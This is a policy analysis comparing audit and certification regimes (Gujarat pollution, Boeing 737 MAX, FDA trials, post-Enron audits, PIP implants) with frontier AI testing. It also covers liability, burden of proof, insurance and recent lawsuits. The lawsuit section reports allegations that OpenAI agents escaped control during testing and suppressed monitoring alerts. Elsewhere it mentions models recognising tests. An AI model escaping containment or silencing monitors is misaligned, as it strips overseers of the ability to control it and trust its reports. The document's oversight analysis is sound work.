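The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blamed excessive delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities was more cautious, writing that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that the panel also found the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to oversee MCAS. The panel's view fits the longer record better, since the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation seems to have failed here because the people who knew about the danger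 had no duty to report it, and the people they might have told didn't know what to ask.

AI companies' safety teams are even less independent than Boeing's representatives, who had a formal role at the regulator. But that role may not be enough to make people speak up. An expert panel that later reviewed Boeing for the FAA interviewed staff with delegated authority who still doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

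### Medicines that companies test and regulators judge

An American drug company designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial before it begins, and the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. FDA reviewers often comment on a trial's design in advance. They then receive the data on individual patients, so they can redo the company's analysis, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites. The fees companies pay towards this work are the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

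The thalidomide case shows how much a regulator can achieve without running a test. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, already sold in Europe as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. The law then let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she had to keep sending the application back as incomplete. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors in other countries had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States had only a small number of cases because Kelsey had kept the drug off the market. Some of those occurred because the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use. Congress then changed the law so that the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold, and the agency also gained control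 over trials.

The FDA also sees results that companies would rather not publicize. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The files contained 74 trials, and FDA reviewers considered 38 of them positive. Of the other 36, companies and researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they had succeeded. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. The companies had run all of these trials, and the FDA could judge the results properly because it had the failures too.

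The FDA can judge a drug only by what its trials measure. In 1999 it approved the painkiller Vioxx after trials that were too short and too small to show whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A later trial gave early warnings, but the FDA was slow to act on them. Millions of people had taken Vioxx by 2004, when the manufacturer withdrew it after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk.

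### Company accounts before and after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. At the time, accounting firms supervised one another through peer review. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that another large firm, Deloitte, had reviewed its work and given it a clean report.

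In 2002 Congress replaced peer review of the auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from the work. A levy on listed companies pays for most of this. Congress also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not do so.

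Inspection seems to help. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors visit audit firms in their countries. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, all with clients that sold shares in the United States. It found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

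Public inspection of auditors didn't make audits reliable in the United States. In 46% of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately chooses riskier audits, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct, so the share of all audited accounts that are wrong is much lower. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because former board employees had helped the firm find out in advance which of its audits would be inspected, and KPMG staff had then improved the paperwork.

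### A certifier that never tested the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. European law did not require a public body to approve implants before sale. Instead, manufacturers hired a "notified body", a certifier authorized by a national government. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

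According to a 2017 European Court of Justice judgment on a patient's claim, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. But the court ruled that the law didn't require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read such records unless they had signs of a problem.

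French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A British government review later found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the silicone was toxic. The EU has since required certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

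The fact that PIP paid its certifier explains only part of the failure. A public inspector who announced each visit and never opened an implant would probably have missed the silicone too. But payment helps explain why the certifier had little reason to do more than the law required, since a manufacturer could replace a certifier it found too demanding.

PIP's certifier checked the manufacturer's quality control system, which looked fine. The White House accord on AI has a similar weakness, since its auditors need only check a company's internal controls.

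| Case | Who designed the test | Who collected the evidence | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Regulator and court | Auditor the plant chose and paid | Auditor, then the regulator | 29% of readings were false passes |
| Gujarat, new rules | Regulator and court | Randomly assigned auditor, with surprise rechecks | Auditor, then the regulator | About 5% were false passes, and pollution fell |
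| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing | Boeing staff acting for the FAA, and the FAA | The FAA misunderstood MCAS, and two planes crashed |
| American medicines | Company, with FDA advice | Company | FDA | The FDA sees failed trials but can miss rarer or slower harms |
| Company accounts after Enron | Auditor, under the board's standards | Auditor the company hires | Auditor, whose work the board inspects | Better audits, but inspectors still find many weak ones |
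| PIP implants | Company and certifier, under EU rules | Company | Certifier the company hired | The certifier missed the fraud for years |

### How much carries over to AI

The Gujarat rechecks worked because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution and what the limit was. AI has no agreed limits, but a second team could still rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests on the same saved copy of the model, which would catch coding errors and invented results. This would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, since a saved model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But if the original test was too weak to bring out a dangerous ability, repeating it would miss that ability again, so somebody outside the company would also have to write new tests.

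Governments don't have to wait for settled standards before they judge a product. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove their products' effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the FDA didn't spell out what that meant until 1970. Kelsey could see without a pass mark that thalidomide's maker had too little evidence. An AI regulator could likewise send back a developer's report for covering only three attempts at a hard task. This power is easier to abuse when the standard is vague, as the order against Fable 5 suggests. A regulator can reduce that risk by telling the company what evidence is missing, as Kelsey did.

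The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle to copying the FDA. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, long enough for OpenAI to release several new models. A drug's molecule also doesn't change during the review. The 737 MAX and the PIP implants are closer to AI in this respect, because their makers changed them without the knowledge of the people checking them. AI developers could be required to report every significant change to their testers. The testers could also keep a digital fingerprint of the model they examined and compare it with the one on sale. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a new tool or a weaker filter, so they would need to check those separately.

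AI also has far fewer companies. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for hundreds of plants, so an auditor who annoyed one plant could easily find work at another. An AI evaluator assigned at random would soon be assigned to the same developer again. Payment from a common fund would still help, because the developer couldn't end the contract. Duflo and colleagues think auditors' reputations may matter more in a concentrated market, but they note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not produced reliable reports without a regulator. Andersen's collapse after Enron left only four large accounting firms, and a regulator will hesitate to close one of them. It would also hesitate to close one of the two or three groups able to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

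With only a small number of developers to oversee, a public body could recheck every frontier model instead of a fifth of them. But the small number also increases the danger seen at the FAA, where managers who dealt with one huge manufacturer year after year sometimes sided with it against their own engineers. AI regulators would face a similar temptation with Anthropic or OpenAI, especially if they relied on those companies for computing power and technical help.

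The hardest difference to deal with is how much harm a single failure could do. Gujarat could tolerate false passes on one reading in 20, because one dirty factory does limited damage and the regulator will see it again next year. Investors put up with many poor audits for much the same reason. Aviation and medicine have become safer partly by learning from accidents. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, and the world learned how dangerous Vioxx was from people who had taken it. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the lesson might come too late to contain the harm.

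For the most severe risks, then, at least two teams should test the model separately, because a more honest auditor isn't enough. Suppose each team misses a certain danger one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. If the second team uses the first team's tests, both may still miss it one time in five. This is a good reason to keep company testing, which finds many dangers early, and to add outsiders who write their own tests rather than only read the company's results.

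A duty to hand over bad results would work for AI despite all of these differences, because it requires neither a settled standard nor a product that changes slowly. The FDA could act on drug companies' failed trials because it received them, but the FAA never received Boeing's simulator result. Developers could be required to give a regulator the results of every test they ran for a severe danger, including tests they stopped early or decided not to publish. This would take little work compared with running the tests, though the regulator would need staff who could understand the results.

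The most relevant finding for AI today may be what happened at the Gujarat plants that only slightly exceeded pollution limits. Their auditors began to report honestly, but the regulator rarely punished small violations, and the plants carried on much as before. Western governments have not yet said what test result would be bad enough to stop a frontier model, so a developer that receives an honest but unwelcome report is usually free to carry on too.

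## Who answers for harm when a tested system fails

A developer that carries on after a bad test result may have to defend that decision in court if somebody gets hurt. A law can make different parties responsible for running tests, proving that a product is safe enough, and paying for harm. American vaccine makers, for example, run the trials and have to convince the FDA, but a family whose child is injured by a vaccine must usually apply first to a public fund.

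| Product in the United States | Who runs most tests | Who has to prove what | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name medicines | Manufacturer | Manufacturer proves safety before sale | Manufacturer, if a patient wins in court |
| Childhood vaccines | Manufacturer | Manufacturer proves safety before sale | Mostly a public fund, from a tax on each dose |
| Nuclear power | Operator | Operator proves safety before getting a licence | Insurers, then all operators jointly, up to a cap |
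| Frontier models | Developer | Nobody before release; the injured person proves fault afterwards | Developer, if the injured person wins |

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Even a fairly capable model could fail to break into a hardened network ten times in a row by chance. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 1%, a tester would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

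A government that must prove danger before it can stop a release has no grounds to act after ten failed attempts. If the developer must instead prove that the success rate is below 1%, it can't launch until it has paid for another 290 attempts. Those would cost less than $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs against UK AISI's network.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also changes the public tester's job. The tester has to decide what evidence would be good enough and check the developer's submission for weaknesses, such as poor tools or signs that the model recognised the test. It no longer has to find the danger itself, perhaps in four days. METR's October review of Anthropic judged the risk probably low but the evidence far from adequate. Anthropic could not have gone ahead on that finding if it had to rule out misalignment, even though a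 government that had to prove danger could not have stopped it.

TechEquity, a campaign group, wants developers to carry this burden, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The main danger is that officials could keep asking for more evidence, so a law would also have to set a standard that a reasonably safe model could meet.

### What negligence law expects of a developer

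California's civil code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A person suing a developer normally has to prove that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this caused the harm. Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer had tested the model's hacking ability with poor tools. If it sued, the hospital would need experts to say that a reasonable developer would have used better ones. It would also have to show that a better test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to add a safeguard that stopped this attack. The developer can dispute every step, so many claims about bad testing would probably fail for lack of proof that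 the testing caused the harm.

The hospital's case is much easier if the developer ran a good test and ignored the result. An internal message warning about hospital attacks shows that the company could foresee the harm, and a California jury can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety. This might tempt companies not to look for dangers, but negligence also covers what a company should have known. A developer that skips an obvious test can therefore still be sued, though its carelessness may be harder to prove.

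If most developers run a certain test, skipping it is good evidence of carelessness. But a company that runs only the customary tests can still be found negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This rule is especially important for frontier AI, where a handful of developers could otherwise set their own legal standard by all testing badly. A jury may also consider whether a company kept the promises in its safety framework, although a broken promise doesn't automatically prove negligence.

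### When the government has approved the product

In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and the catheter burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic, partly for negligent testing. The FDA had approved the device through its strictest process, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that this approval barred most of the couple's claims.

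Federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a state's negligence law imposes such requirements, because a jury could in effect demand a safer design than the one the FDA had approved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that Congress had passed the law to protect patients, not to take away their right to sue. Patients can still bring some claims if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

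Approval doesn't always protect a company. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a Medtronic pacemaker that had reached the market through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours on average and mainly checked that a device resembled an existing one. In 2009 the Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her award against a drug maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The law on medicines had no clause like the one that protected Medtronic in another case.

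UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement and set no binding safety requirements, so their tests don't protect developers from legal claims over harm. A mandatory federal review could, especially if Congress overrode state laws in the same bill, as Senate negotiators considered doing in September. A developer might then argue that passing a test lasting a few days barred every claim about its model's design. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that approval is only evidence that the developer took care.

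An injured person usually can't make the government pay either. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims that the FAA had negligently certified a Boeing 707 on which a fire killed more than 120 people. It held that how thoroughly to check aircraft was a policy judgment the agency could not be sued over. Four years later the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without test data the rules required. A public tester that must follow specific procedures is therefore easier to hold to account than one that decides how much to test.

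### California's abandoned liability shield

SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations, started as a plan to protect developers that passed a private check. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If a model was certified when an injury occurred, anyone sued over the injury would have had a complete defence unless they had acted intentionally. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

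The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good private standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were bad. TechEquity and two other advocacy groups warned that a developer could escape liability even if its armed drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found its terms too vague, and the trade group TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies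 and give companies more say.

In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. This gave developers much weaker protection, since a claimant already has to prove carelessness and could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence. The summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) shows that the presumption was also gone by January 2026. In July, an Assembly committee added a sentence that remained in the final law, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do without the bill.

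### Protection for evaluators

A company could sue a researcher who tests its model without permission, or close the researcher's account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. This protection would not reduce the rights of people harmed by a dangerous model.

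Victims could also sue an evaluator who missed the danger, so Brundage and colleagues want limited protection for careful evaluators. An evaluator that earned $500,000 per audit would need to complete 2,000 audits to cover the cost of a $1 billion disaster. Without protection, an evaluator might refuse the work, or accept it but qualify its report so heavily that nobody could use it.

Trade groups, by contrast, wanted auditors to face "legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence", in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). This would encourage careful work, but it would also let a developer share liability with its auditor.

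Too much legal protection for those who test AI systems could leave injured people with nobody to compensate them. The developer might point to a clean audit as proof of care, while the evaluator and the government each claimed immunity. The manufacturer of the PIP breast implants went bankrupt, so many of the women who had received them sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. French courts disagreed for years before a Paris appeals court found the certifier negligent in 2021. If the law had protected certifiers, these women would have had almost nobody to claim against.

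A narrower rule could protect an evaluator from liability if it made an honest mistake while using published methods, but not if it hid a conflict of interest or reported tests it never ran. The developer would remain fully liable, so victims would lose little as long as the developer could afford to pay.

### What the current lawsuits allege

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In September he asked the court to stop the company from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that he argues OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology. If the court agreed, it would order outside control that no federal law requires.

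The court had not ruled by mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until more safeguards were in place. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, although OpenAI also had to deal with the Hugging Face break-in.

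Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

California's suit of 16 November is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI withheld details from investigators. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed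 only 27 of these incidents. Even if those numbers are right, they don't prove concealment on their own, because OpenAI may have thought the other incidents too minor to announce.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman as saying the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

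California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each misled user as a violation by both, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking a court order to change the company's practices. That order could affect OpenAI's testing more than a fine would.

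Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. If that is true, better testing alone would not make the models safe. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). This claim bears on whether they can sue, because private parties can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. No court had ruled on the allegations by 13 November.

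Both California complaints draw on the companies' own disclosures. According to Boone, the attorney general cites OpenAI's report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that publishing less is safer. But lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents they would never publish, so it is hard to say whether outsiders end up knowing more or less. American aviation reduces the incentive to withhold information by letting pilots who promptly report certain unintentional violations avoid a penalty. AI law could offer something similar for incident reports without shielding companies from victims' claims.

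### Whether liability and insurance can discipline testing

Liability can already make some testing more careful, because courts can find a developer negligent without a finished set of standards. It should work best for harms like a break-in during a badly contained test, where the victim can identify the developer and the developer can afford to pay. It works less well when a criminal uses a model and the victim never learns which one. Court cases can also take years, and a developer may release many new models in that time.

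Liability is weakest for the largest harms. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, a pandemic that its model helped to start would cost $10 trillion, and a better test would cut the yearly chance of this by one in 10,000. That reduction is worth $1 billion a year to the public, but only $100 million to the developer's owners, since they can't lose more than the company is worth. Fear of liability might therefore persuade them to pay for a $50 million test but not a $500 million one. Liability payments also couldn't compensate the people who died.

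As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. Developers would pay for some of their near misses while they still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and a developer whose first serious failure was the catastrophe would escape the extra charge.

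Insurers could charge less for a well-tested model or refuse to cover an untested one, but only if they are willing to sell such cover at all. The nonprofits' complaint cites a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers can't cover such an incident, a law requiring full insurance would effectively ban frontier models.

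The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and capped the operators' liability in 1957. Today each nuclear site must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A pool like this would give AI developers a reason to check one another's testing, since each would pay for the others' failures. But it would give them little financial reason to prevent damage above the cap, and nuclear operators also must satisfy a federal regulator that can shut down a plant before anyone gets hurt.
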